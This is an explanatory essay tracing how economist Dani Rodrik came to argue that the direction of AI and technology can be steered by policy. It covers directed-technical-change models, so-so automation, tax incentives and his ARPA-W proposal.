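# Dani Rodrik's argument that the direction of AI and technology is a policy choice

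## The question and how Rodrik came to it

Economists have long studied which jobs new technology eliminates, which ones it creates, and whose pay it raises. Most of the resulting policy advice is that workers should stay in school longer, retrain or move. A smaller number of economists ask whether governments, firms and unions could also adapt technology to workers by influencing which technologies people develop. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this question more urgent, because a company can use it to do an employee's job or to help the employee do that job better.

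Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that societies have more choice over the direction of technology than they usually think. He is best known for his work on how poor countries grow and on the costs of globalization, the subject of his book *The Globalization Paradox*.

Rodrik had already disputed a similar claim of inevitability about globalization. His lecture slides titled *Globalization* (2025) quote Bill Clinton's description of it as "the economic equivalent of a force of nature, like wind or water." Rodrik spent much of his career arguing that governments had written the rules of globalization and could rewrite them. He came late to a similar argument about technology.

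### The account he argues against

In the usual account, computers and automated machinery raise the demand for people with more education and lower it for people with less, a pattern economists call skill-biased technological change. Mid-paid factory, clerical and sales jobs disappear first in this account. In *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, a proposal for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Rodrik (2022) charted the result for the United States, where medium-paid occupations shrank between 1980 and 2019 while low-paid and high-paid ones grew.

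Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, also Harvard economists, gave this account its best-known image in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*. The pay gap between graduates and everyone else narrows when schools turn out educated workers faster than technology raises the demand for them, and widens when schools fall behind. The remedy is then more education, including for adults. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, emphasized adult learning and social protection in its 2019 report on the future of work, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reshaping Economic Strategy After COVID 19* (2020).

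Rodrik accepts most of the facts in this account but rejects its assumption that the direction of technology is exogenous. Economists call something exogenous when its causes lie outside the system they are studying. If technology's direction were exogenous, neither the economy nor politics would decide what kind of technology arrives, and society could only adapt. In the 2022 proposal, Rodrik complained that the education story treats technology's direction as "essentially exogenous and out of our control," which he called "curiously one-sided."

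Direction here means which kinds of technology people develop and adopt, not how fast technology advances. Labor-replacing technology, or automation, takes over tasks that people were doing, such as packing boxes in a factory. Labor-complementing technology makes workers more capable or gives them new tasks. After mobile phones reached Kerala, in India, fishermen there could find out which local market was paying best before they landed their catch, and their profits rose by 8 percent on average. Rodrik often calls this second kind "labor-friendly" or "employment-friendly."

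He also has a more practical objection to education as the remedy, which holds even if technology is exogenous. *The good jobs challenge* (Rodrik, 2019) points out that the benefits of training come later and that it does little for people already in the workforce. Technology may also advance faster than a society can educate its new workers. These points support doing something besides education, but they do not show that technology should be changed, and Rodrik did not draw that conclusion for several years.

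### Technology as a given, 2015 to 2018

In *From Welfare State to Innovation State*, published in January 2015, Rodrik (2015) warned of "the specter of job-killing technology" and compared it to the challenge socialist movements had posed to Europe's governments a century earlier. He called skill- and capital-intensive technologies the main cause of the rise in inequality since the late 1970s, and he expected the trend to continue. DeLong (2016) reposted the passage on the cause of inequality in *Must-read*.

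"It doesn't have to be this way," he added. But he proposed changing who owned the new technologies, not the technologies themselves. Governments would set up public venture funds, take stakes in a wide range of inventions, and pay citizens a "social innovation" dividend out of the profits, a scheme excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2015). Workers who lost their jobs to a machine would own a small share of it.

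At the time, he mainly studied factories in poorer countries. Historically, manufacturing's share of jobs and output rose as a country got richer, then fell as it got richer still. In *Premature Deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2015) found that this share was now peaking at a lower level, and at lower incomes, than it had in earlier industrializers. Latin America was especially hard hit, while Asian exporters of manufactures largely escaped. Rodrik attributed the trend to globalization and labor-saving technological progress. In the simple model he built to interpret it, technology enters as a shock that countries either cope with or fail to cope with.

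The following year, in *Innovation Is Not Enough*, Rodrik (2016) argued that optimists and pessimists about technology disagreed less about the pace of invention than about how far inventions would spread. In the United States, information technology and media had seen the fastest productivity growth since 2005, but they made up less than 10 percent of GDP. Government services and health care made up more than a quarter and had seen almost no productivity growth. Rodrik did not address which kinds of technology people were inventing. He returned to the question of spread in a 2023 Jordan Times column, *Focus on productivity, not technology*, where he applied his earlier point to large language models.

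*New Technologies, Global Value chains, and Developing Economies* (Rodrik 2018) is the most technical of these early works and the first to explain the direction of technology. Global value chains are production networks in which large firms split the making of a product into tasks and place them in different countries. Rodrik argued that new technologies hurt poor countries in two ways. They require more skills, which poor countries lack, and they make it harder to compensate for what is missing with cheap manual labor, because global buyers set standards of precision that handwork often cannot meet. African smallholders face this problem when they try to sell fruit and vegetables to European supermarkets.

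He put both effects into one equation for a firm's output:

y = A · [α(aL)^ρ + (1 − α)S^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y is output, L is unskilled labor, and S is everything else the firm needs, such as machinery and skilled staff. A is the firm's general efficiency, α sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and a measures how much each unskilled worker gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the firm must use the inputs in fixed proportions. Rodrik assumed a value below 1, which means unskilled workers cannot easily replace machines and skills. When a rises, the firm gets more out of each unskilled worker but mostly needs more machines and skills to go with them, so relative demand shifts toward S.

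Rodrik then supposed that wages in poor countries are a fifth of those in rich ones and that firms there are on average half as efficient. He counted a firm as viable if its unit costs were no higher than in a rich country. Tripling a reduces the share of viable firms from 55 to 46 percent when σ is 0.8, and from 42 to 19 percent when σ is 0.4, so each problem makes the other worse. These numbers are illustrative, with wages held fixed, and Rodrik conceded there was little systematic evidence of σ falling over time.

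To explain why technology takes this form, Rodrik pointed to work by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Fabrizio Zilibotti. In their account, innovators respond to the relative prices of different kinds of labor and equipment. Rich countries have plenty of skilled workers, so innovators there design for skilled workers, and poor countries import the results. By 2018, then, technology was no longer strictly exogenous in Rodrik's work, because it had economic causes. But those causes lay in rich countries, effectively beyond the control of governments in Addis Ababa or Dhaka. His remedy, which he called "domestic integration," was for governments to help advanced firms past specific obstacles in return for the firms using more local suppliers and workers. He did not suggest trying to change what innovators in rich countries were designing.

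### 2019, and a precedent

The suggestion came in February 2019, in a couple of sentences. In *The good jobs challenge* Rodrik wrote that governments in developed countries too often subsidize labor-replacing technologies when they could be pushing innovation "to augment rather than replace less skilled workers." He immediately limited the claim. Such policies would make little difference to developing countries, whose firms would still have to meet the standards of global supply chains with the technologies that existed. (He later dropped the limit: in a 2022 column, Project Syndicate's *Reviving Appropriate Technology*, he argued that reorienting innovation would benefit both groups of countries.)

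That November he and Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, finished a much longer paper, *Building a Good Jobs Economy* (Rodrik and Sabel 2019). It def

ines a good job as stable, formal employment with core labor protections and enough pay for a middle-class life by local standards, ideally with a career path and some responsibility. Its central claim is that good jobs carry an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Just as a factory owner who pollutes a river does not bear the full cost, an employer who closes a plant does not bear the full cost of the addiction, crime, broken families and political extremism that tend to follow. Employers therefore create fewer good jobs than would be best for society. The externality matters for the later argument because it gives governments a reason to intervene in firms' decisions, including decisions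 about technology.

Rodrik and Sabel treated technology in two ways in the paper. They observed that firms adopt worker-replacing technologies when wages rise, which makes adoption a response to incentives, but for most of the paper they described automation and digital technology as "trends" that worsen the shortage of good jobs. They discussed DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the network protocols underlying the internet, at length as a lesson in how to supervise projects when nobody knows what will work. Rodrik did not propose a DARPA for labor-friendly inventions until three years later. He and Sabel waited until near the end of the paper to list the direction of technological change among the questions that belong at the heart of political economy. By December Rodrik was blunter, writing in *In the age of inequality, there is a need for sensible solutions* (2019) that government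 support for innovation "must be directed toward explicitly employment-friendly technologies."

Anthony Atkinson, a British economist who spent his career on inequality, made this case before Rodrik did, in *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015). That same year, Rodrik was predicting that existing trends would continue and proposing a dividend. In 2022 he credited Atkinson with the view that the direction of technological change is not autonomous and that firms and innovators should not decide it alone.

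### Giving up on factories

For most of his career, Rodrik thought good jobs would come from manufacturing, which made the direction of technology a secondary matter. The figures in his 2022 proposal show why he stopped believing that manufacturing would provide them.

Manufacturing employed more than a third of American workers during the Second World War but fewer than 9 percent by 2022. Over the same period, its share of national output, measured at constant prices, hardly changed. To see whether American policy was to blame for the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs, Rodrik looked at eight other economies, including China, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The share fell in all eight. In South Korea it fell from 26 to 17 percent between 1990 and 2018, even though manufacturing grew from 20 to 29 percent of output, about as good a result as a government can hope for from industrial policy.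 Korean firms had stayed competitive partly by installing robots.

If manufacturing loses jobs even when it succeeds, most good jobs will have to come from services such as retail, hospitality and care. Those jobs pay badly, and Rodrik thinks this is largely because productivity is low. Raising productivity without cutting jobs takes a particular kind of technology, so Rodrik, a specialist in industrialization, began writing about what inventors should develop. Some of the older thinking remained, however. A few pages before citing Atkinson, he attributed the loss of factory jobs partly to "autonomous trends in innovation," by which he probably meant trends that foreign competition had not caused.

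Rodrik explained his change of mind in May 2026 in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, reprinted by Social Europe. At a Harvard gathering, an African policymaker had told him how much he loved "The Manufacturing Imperative," a column Rodrik had published 15 years earlier, and pointed out that Rodrik was now arguing nearly the opposite. Rodrik admitted this and wrote that he still thought broad industrialization was desirable but no longer thought it was feasible. Mexico had multiplied its manufactured exports more than tenfold since joining the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1994, but its productivity had declined. In Ethiopia, manufacturing employment had grown mainly through small informal workshops, which lowered productivity. He estimated that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers have jobs that don't require a university education or face international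 competition. He concluded that neither industrialization nor education can be the answer for them.

Amodio (2026), in *Can We Really Skip the Factory?*, also found that automation had weakened the link between manufacturing output and jobs, and added that China now competes very efficiently in the labor-intensive industries where poor countries used to begin industrializing.

Rodrik dated his change of mind to "the last five, six years" in a 2026 podcast, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Manufacturing won't save us—but the service sector might*. But he already had doubts in 2018, when he was asking what would replace manufacturing. He had no alternative then, because he had found that across countries the service sectors with the best productivity growth tended to shed labor.

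He has since become more hopeful about services. Rodrik (2026) reports in *Services Now Outpace Manufacturing as the Engine of Development* that American labor productivity grew by 4.4 percent a year in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail between 2000 and 2024, but only 0.2 percent in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure weakens part of his own argument. If output per hour in American factories barely rose after 2000, labor-saving machinery cannot explain much of the fall in factory jobs since then, and imports or weak demand must explain more of it. The technological explanation fits South Korea better than it fits the United States in recent decades.

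Faster productivity growth in services also hasn't produced many good jobs so far. In the podcast, Rodrik said that American retailers and restaurants had raised productivity with technologies that split the work into smaller tasks and lead to worse treatment of workers, even where pay at the bottom rose somewhat.

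## Rodrik's case that society can choose, and the policies he proposes

Rodrik first made the whole argument in March 2020, in a Jordan Times column titled *Technology for all*. It begins with the gap between the skills most workers have and the skills new technologies require. Schools can narrow this gap by teaching people more, but inventors can also narrow it by designing technology for the skills people already have. Rodrik cited his Harvard colleague Ricardo Hausmann, who wants jobs for the workers we have, "not the workers we wish we had."

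This leaves open whether anyone can change what inventors do. The case for steering, which means using public policy to change technology's direction, depends on showing that the direction responds to things a government controls. Rodrik and Stantcheva (2021), in *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem*, named four: public research programs, private finance, taxes, and the balance of power at work. (Stefanie Stantcheva is also an economist at Harvard.)

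### What determines the direction

Governments already choose between technologies when they decide what research to fund. In the 2000s, DARPA held competitions for driverless vehicles to reduce battlefield casualties. On its website, the agency credits the competitions with creating the research community that made autonomous cars nearly certain to arrive. Rodrik argues that an agency more concerned about jobs might have pushed for something else. If DARPA's account of its own success is right, the example shows that a government can bring a technology forward, though not that it can hold one back.

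Businesses carry out most research and development (72 percent of it in the United States), as Rodrik (2020) noted in *Democratising innovation*. But they depend on patents, tax credits and publicly funded science, and he thought governments asked for very little in return. DARPA was the largest American program for high-tech innovation, and its clean-energy counterpart, ARPA-E, had barely a tenth of DARPA's budget. He wrote that no government had a program devoted to labor-friendly technology.

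Much of the private money for new companies comes from venture capital investors, who buy stakes in young firms. They prefer ideas that pay off fairly soon, which puts inventions with slow or widely shared benefits at a disadvantage. They are also a narrow group. Rodrik cited work by Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, who found that the top 5 percent of American venture investors raised half of the capital. About two-thirds of the industry was in the areas around San Francisco, New York and Boston. Three-quarters of the partners with a board seat at top firms had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. Rodrik inferred that such people fund what matters to people like themselves. That is plausible, but these figures don't show that the investors prefer automation.

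Taxes affect the choice more directly. Most rich countries tax wages through income and payroll taxes but tax investment in machinery lightly, partly by letting firms deduct the cost of equipment from their profits. Because a company gets a tax break for buying a robot but not for creating a good job, it may buy a machine that does the work no better than the person it replaces. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" because they displace workers but raise productivity little.

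Finally, the choice depends on who makes it. A company can use much the same digital system to track a warehouse worker's every movement or to let her organize her own work. Rodrik implied that tracking was the more common use. Where workers have a say, managers need their agreement before reorganizing the work around a new machine. Rodrik and Stantcheva conceded that workers might use this power to block anything that threatened a job, but they thought it could also offset the incentives to automate too much.

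In his 2022 proposal for the Hamilton Project, Rodrik added two more influences. Competition from low-wage countries encourages firms in rich countries to save labor, and innovators share informal norms about which inventions are worth making. He hoped these norms might change, as attitudes to the environment had.

Tesla is Rodrik's favorite example of a company with a choice. In 2016 Elon Musk announced that robots would build the Model 3 in a fully automated factory, codenamed Alien Dreadnought, at speeds no human could match. By mid-2018 the plan had failed and Tesla was close to financial collapse. Musk set up a new assembly line staffed by people and admitted on Twitter that "humans are underrated." Meanwhile, BMW and Mercedes had planned their automation around human workers, using lightweight robots that can safely work beside them.

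Tesla's experience supports Rodrik's claim that firms can choose among technologies and that business leaders can put too much faith in automation. It is weaker evidence that governments need to intervene, because Tesla lost money on its mistake and corrected it within two years.

His example from medicine is AI that would let nurses do some of the work now reserved for physicians, such as diagnosis. Acemoglu and Restrepo had suggested this in 2018, along with AI that helps teachers tailor lessons to each student. The obstacle is partly legal and professional. Physicians can keep less-credentialed staff from doing advanced tasks, so a hospital might own the technology and still be unable to use it this way. Home-care aides face more extreme restrictions, since rules often bar them from changing a bandage or giving eye drops. If a government paid for the invention but left these rules in place,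 the spending might do very little good.

### Why firms choose badly

Rodrik thinks policy is needed because firms don't always choose the technologies that are best for everyone, a problem he attributes to the good-jobs externality. In *On Productivism*, Rodrik (2023) applied this idea to automation, arguing that when a company automates a production line, society may suffer long-term damage that the company's managers and shareholders don't take into account.

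Rodrik's 2022 proposal cited an estimate of this cost by Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers, who put it at between 21 and 36 percent of a low-income worker's wage. They counted the cost to the public budget and to the family when someone is out of work, plus the tendency of joblessness to spread through a community.

An invented example shows how such a cost can reverse the choice between two technologies. A warehouse employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each. It can buy robots that eliminate 50 jobs, or tools that help all 100 people work faster and make fewer mistakes. Suppose the 50 displaced workers would not find other jobs, and each would cost the community $10,000 a year.

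| Per year (invented figures) | Robots | Tools for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Added profit | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Jobs lost | 50 | 0 |
| Cost to the community | $500,000 | $0 |
| Profit minus that cost | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

The warehouse buys the robots because they earn it $200,000 more than the tools would. Society ends up $300,000 worse off than with the tools, even before counting what the 50 workers lose. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. The robots would be better for society too if most of the 50 soon found similar jobs and the cost to the community fell below $4,000 per lost job, or if the robots added $2 million to profit. The externality is a reason to discourage some automation, but a government would need a fair amount of information to know which automation to discourage.

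### Why a subsidy may not be enough

The textbook remedy is to pay the firm for the benefit it ignores, which economists call a Pigovian subsidy. A subsidy of $10,000 a year for every job the warehouse kept would make the tools the more profitable choice. Rodrik accepts that this is the best policy when a government knows how large the externality is and how firms will respond, but he doubts that governments usually know either.

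Rodrik bases one of his arguments on a 1974 article about pollution by the economist Martin Weitzman. A regulator who doesn't know what it costs firms to clean up can put a price on pollution and risk getting too little clean-up, or set a limit and risk making firms spend too much. The limit is better when the extra pollution would do more harm than the extra spending. Rodrik argued that a community that badly needs good jobs may similarly do better with a target for the number of jobs than with a payment for each one.

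But a fixed target also assumes that someone knows what is achievable. In the warehouse example, both technologies exist and everyone knows what they earn. In practice, the tools may not exist yet, the firm may not know whether they would work, and the town may not have decided what it considers a good job. Rodrik therefore wants the government and firms to set targets together and revise them as they learn. A local agency would offer a firm the help it needs, such as customized training, better infrastructure or technical advice. In return, the firm would provisionally commit to a number of good jobs at each skill level and report regularly on its progress. It would lose the help if it failed to report, lied, or persistently fell short of what similar firms had managed.

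He cites some evidence that this works better than tax breaks. Tim Bartik of the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, found that customized services for businesses can create jobs at a much lower cost than tax breaks. Yet American governments, mostly state and local, were spending more than $46 billion a year on tax incentives for business and about $1 billion on customized training and advice. This evidence is about bringing jobs to a place, however, so it is of little help in judging whether the same methods would change what people invent.

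Rodrik and Stantcheva also cite a study that is somewhat awkward for their argument. A British program in areas of high unemployment paid up to 35 percent of the cost of new equipment or modernization, and employment in smaller firms rose. Rodrik and Stantcheva complained that the program subsidized capital instead of good jobs, but the result suggests that cheaper machinery can sometimes increase employment, presumably because the firms that buy it grow.

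### The instruments

Rodrik has worked out one proposal in detail, a US federal agency called ARPA-W (the W stands for workers). He proposed in 2022 that it fund early-stage technologies, including AI, that complement people with mid-level skills and education. It would favor inventions that let these workers do more kinds of tasks, tailor services to individual customers, and receive a larger share of the value they help produce.

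ARPA-W would copy DARPA's way of managing research. DARPA hires program directors for three to five years, and they agree on milestones with the teams they fund. The teams report every quarter, and the agency rates each project green, yellow or red. A red rating brings site visits and closer supervision. If the project doesn't recover, the director ends it, usually three to six months after sending a warning letter. Directors change or drop many milestones along the way.

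Rodrik did not give a budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor*, a separate proposal to the Biden administration, asked for $100 million a year for five years. That agency would have looked for breakthroughs on workforce problems such as mismatches between workers' skills and employers' needs.

Rodrik expected critics to object that governments are bad at picking winners, and he answered that they only have to be good at dropping losers. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving $535 million in federal loan guarantees, but the same program also backed Tesla, which repaid its $465 million loan early. This is a reasonable defense of public investment, but Tesla is an odd precedent for ARPA-W because it later tried to create a factory that could run without workers.

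ARPA-W would also have to judge whether a technology would complement labor before anyone had used it. Rodrik quoted Acemoglu's suggestion to look at labor's share of the value that a firm or industry produces, which falls with automation and rises when technology creates new tasks. That share can be measured only after firms adopt a technology, so the agency would have to predict it when choosing among proposals. Rodrik acknowledged that the agency's targets and benchmarks had yet to be developed.

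His other proposals are less detailed. He and Stantcheva suggested that governments apply a "prospective employment test" when choosing which innovation to fund. The test would rank inventions that create new tasks for people with low or medium skills highest and so-so technologies lowest. They noted that employment played almost no direct role in how the European Union chose its innovation projects, and suggested using part of an EU investment fund to experiment. They did not explain how officials would score a proposal. They also wanted governments to look for excessive tax incentives to automate, and to consider employment when giving research tax credits. To strengthen workers' voice, they proposed that governments encourage firms to organize work around teams with more autonomy and continuous learning.

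There is no sign that any government had created an ARPA-W or a prospective employment test by late 2026. Rodrik's own slides from December 2025 still wrote "an ARPA-W?" with a question mark. Congress set up a health research agency modeled on DARPA in 2022, but its later bills on AI and work proposed different remedies. One U.S. Senate bill would pay for technology education and for training workers in the industries most affected by AI. Another, the AI Workforce Prepare Act, would improve labor-market data and create a research hub, according to FedScoop's *Labor-focused Senate bill seeks better data on AI's workforce impact*. Both would help society adapt to AI, an approach Rodrik had called one-sided.

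### From redirecting AI to restraining it

Those slides summarize his book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), in which he looks for policies that would rebuild the middle class, reduce global poverty and slow climate change. Steering technology is now one part of a plan to improve service jobs. The slides include official projections that home health and personal care aides will be the largest American occupation by 2034, with 5.1 million workers. Their median pay was $34,900 in 2024. Rodrik wants employers to give them real-time information about the people they look after and more freedom to act on it, for example by changing mealtimes or taking on more medical tasks. His example is a Finnish program called Smart Aging.

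Rodrik returned to care work in March 2026, in a column that Social Europe published as *Beyond Affordability*. Most discussion of the sector, he wrote, is about a shortage of workers, because it looks at care from the customer's side. Better jobs would attract more workers. Teams of aides who organized their own work could also save money, since fewer aides would quit and fewer patients would need the hospital. But he cited a new paper by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who argue that companies' incentives to adopt technology are often distorted. Companies may prefer systems that keep workers under tight control. His argument up to this point was much the same as in 2020.

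Rodrik's view had changed by April, when he wrote in *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (Rodrik, 2026) that AI could do work for his own research in under half an hour that would take a research assistant several days. He now thought AI might help people with the least skill and education most, because it gives junior customer-service agents access to what senior colleagues know and lets craftsmen take on more demanding work. If so, the market is already supplying some of the technology that ARPA-W was meant to fund.

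He was more worried that people would stop thinking for themselves than that they would lose their jobs, and he cited a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, all at MIT. In the model, people use both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation. Someone who works to learn about her own problem also adds a little to general knowledge. AI can supply knowledge of her situation directly, so she gets a better result with less effort, but she and everyone else then add less to general knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge can settle at a low level or, in the extreme case, disappear, and more accurate AI can leave people worse off.

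This is another externality, because the learner ignores what her effort is worth to other people, just as the employer ignores what a job is worth to the town. Rodrik called the extreme case only a theoretical possibility for now. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured how much people's effort responds to AI. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and AI systems that prove new theorems are already doing so. Some evidence supports the model, though. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25 percent.

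The April argument is also in tension with Rodrik's earlier example of the nurse. An AI system that helps her diagnose a patient supplies the kind of particular knowledge that, in the model, discourages people from learning. The same tool could improve her job and weaken her reasons to study medicine. Rodrik did not discuss this conflict. His remedies were about how people use AI. Researchers would disclose what AI had done for them, journals and universities would give more weight to human work, and governments would introduce new regulation.

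In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) admitted that he had long taken comfort in the idea that AI would carry out the work while people supplied the judgment and imagination. By November he had given up that hope too. He had asked a chatbot to advise a president on a shortage of home-care aides, and it wrote a technical memo proposing federal matching grants, changes to Medicaid pay and a visa for caregivers, and added a political strategy he had not requested. When he asked for less conventional ideas, it suggested drafting young people into a National Care Corps and turning empty malls into "care districts." It also rewrote one of his manuscripts as a comedy routine, which made him laugh.

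He compared his alarm to that of the 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who had signed a declaration about AI in September. They feared the loss of conceptual understanding, a different danger from the one in the MIT model. AI could keep producing proofs while fewer people understood them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. He pointed out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

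Rodrik still argues that how AI is used is a choice, and he expects much the same people to make it, including technology firms, employers, professions and governments. In 2020 he wanted them to develop a different kind of AI, but now he mainly wants them to use less of it, and he compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs. Under this approach, no one has to predict which inventions will help workers, but people would have to give up a tool that works.

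According to Sinha (2026), in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, Rodrik also compares the restraint he wants to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Sinha objects that Ulysses had sailors to tie the knots, while a student with a midnight deadline has to resist AI alone. Sinha would have regulators impose the restraint, as they do in aviation, where autopilots do most of the flying but a pilot must still log three takeoffs and landings every 90 days before carrying passengers. Sinha suggests that other professions require their members to complete a set number of cases, drafts or audits without AI.

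## How directed-technical-change economics explains the choice, and where Rodrik differs

Economists argued that invention responds to incentives long before Rodrik took up the idea. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks held that when an input becomes more expensive, people look for inventions that use less of it. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, inventors will try to save labor. But a firm gains just as much from saving a dollar on electricity as from saving a dollar on wages, so it was unclear why expensive labor should attract more inventors than any other cost. Hicks also did not model who does the inventing or how they make money from it.

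Daron Acemoglu's 2002 paper *Directed Technical Change* shares its name with the branch of economics that models how profit determines which technologies people develop.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

In the version Acemoglu taught to students at MIT (*Directed Technological Change and Applications*, 2016), workers are either less-skilled or skilled, and each group makes its own kind of goods with its own kind of machines. An inventor who designs a new machine gets a permanent patent and earns money by selling copies, so she asks which group's machines will earn her more.

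If less-skilled workers are scarce, the goods they make are scarce too and sell for more, which makes machines for producing those goods more valuable. Acemoglu calls this the price effect, and it is close to what Hicks had in mind. But scarcity also means fewer workers to use the machines, so an inventor can sell fewer of them. This market-size effect favors inventing for whichever group is larger.

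The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides which effect wins. When it is above 1, employers can easily replace one group with the other, so prices don't move much and inventors do more for the larger group. When it is below 1, scarcity raises prices sharply and inventors do more for the smaller group. Research money moves between the two fields until a dollar earns the same in both. In the long run this gives:

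N_L/N_H = k · η^σ · (L/H)^(σ−1)

w_L/w_H = k · η^(σ−1) · (L/H)^(σ−2)

L and H are the numbers of less-skilled and skilled workers, N_L and N_H measure the technology available to each group, and w_L and w_H are their wages. η is how much a dollar of research yields for less-skilled workers relative to skilled ones, and k depends on how much buyers want each kind of good.

Suppose a government subsidizes research for less-skilled workers enough to double its relative return, so η doubles. The ratio of technology for less-skilled workers to technology for skilled workers then rises by a factor of 2^σ, and the relative wage of less-skilled workers changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1). The last column of the table shows a different policy, in which the government doesn't subsidize research but doubles the ratio of skilled to less-skilled workers.

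| Elasticity of substitution | Subsidy: relative technology for the less skilled | Subsidy: relative wage of the less skilled | More education: relative wage of the skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.35 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 4 | × 16 | × 8 | × 4 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the subsidy gives less-skilled workers better tools, as intended, but their pay falls relative to that of more-skilled workers. If a clinic needs one nurse for every doctor, and a new tool lets each nurse see twice as many patients, the clinic needs more doctors to keep up with the nurses it already has. The nurses could still earn more than before, since the fall is only in their relative wages. But better technology may not raise less-skilled workers' pay, which is a problem for policies that rely on it to help them.

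The clinic's elasticity of substitution between nurses and doctors depends partly on the law. If a doctor must approve every diagnosis, the clinic needs doctors and nurses in roughly fixed proportions. If nurses may treat patients on their own, they can replace doctors, and the same tool is more likely to raise nurses' pay relative to doctors'. The licensing rules that hinder Rodrik's example of AI for nurses would therefore also affect who gains from it.

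The education column complicates the story of a race between schools and technology. In the model, sending more people to college enlarges the market for technology that suits graduates, so inventors produce more of it. If the elasticity is above 2, this response is strong enough to raise graduates' relative pay. Acemoglu offers this as one explanation for why both the number of graduates and their pay advantage grew in the United States after the 1970s. It also fits the early nineteenth century, when there were many more unskilled workers and new machines replaced skilled artisans in trades such as gun- and clock-making.

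### Which elasticity is right

Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy (1992) produced the best-known American estimate of the elasticity of substitution between college and high-school workers, about 1.4. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024) and concluded that selective publication had made substitution look harder than it is. Their corrected average is 4, with a lower bound of 2 and smaller values in developing countries.

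An elasticity of 4 supports the case for steering technology, since a subsidy for less-skilled workers' technology would then raise their relative pay. It is hard to reconcile with the equation Rodrik used in 2018, which assumed an elasticity below 1, although he was comparing unskilled labor with machinery and skills together. But at 4 the model also predicts that doubling the return to research on less-skilled workers' technology would multiply their relative pay by eight, which is implausible. The model assumes that research money can move freely between fields and that there is unlimited time for it to do so, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

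Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital are much lower. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method. At 0.3, making workers more productive tends to reduce labor's share of income, because firms then need more equipment for them to use. Other economists have estimated a long-run elasticity between 1.2 and 1.5, which would reverse that result. Time may explain part of the difference, since a firm can do little to replace workers with its existing machines but can do a lot once someone invents new ones.

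### Tasks and so-so technology

In the 2002 model, every invention makes some group of workers more productive, and none takes over a worker's job. To study automation, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo needed a different model, in which production consists of many tasks and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labor, an effect called displacement. It also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and may hire people for the tasks that remain. Inventors can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. In the 1910s, for example, assembly lines in car factories created new design, technical and clerical work. In the model, new tasks always raise the demand for labor, but automation raises it only if the savings are large enough to outweigh the displacement.

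So-so technology fails that test because a firm will automate a task even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. The saving may be tiny, but the worker loses the whole task. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of self-checkout machines, which leave customers to do the scanning. A very good machine can harm workers less than a mediocre one because it raises incomes and creates demand elsewhere.

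In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) analyzed American industry data and attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth. But they inferred the new tasks from changes in labor's share of each industry's output, so anything else that lowered that share could look like automation.

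### The tax gap

Taxes can make a so-so machine profitable even when it wastes resources. If a worker costs a firm $20 an hour, including $5 in tax, and a machine that does the same work costs $18, including $1 in tax, the firm saves $2 an hour by buying the machine. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $15 and the machine $17, so the firm would keep the worker.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measured this distortion in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by calculating the effective tax rates on labor and capital. They put the rate on labor at 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, then to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately.

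Congress had scheduled that deduction to shrink by 20 percentage points a year starting in 2023, but in July 2025 it permanently restored the full deduction. The gap is therefore probably about as wide as it was in 2018.

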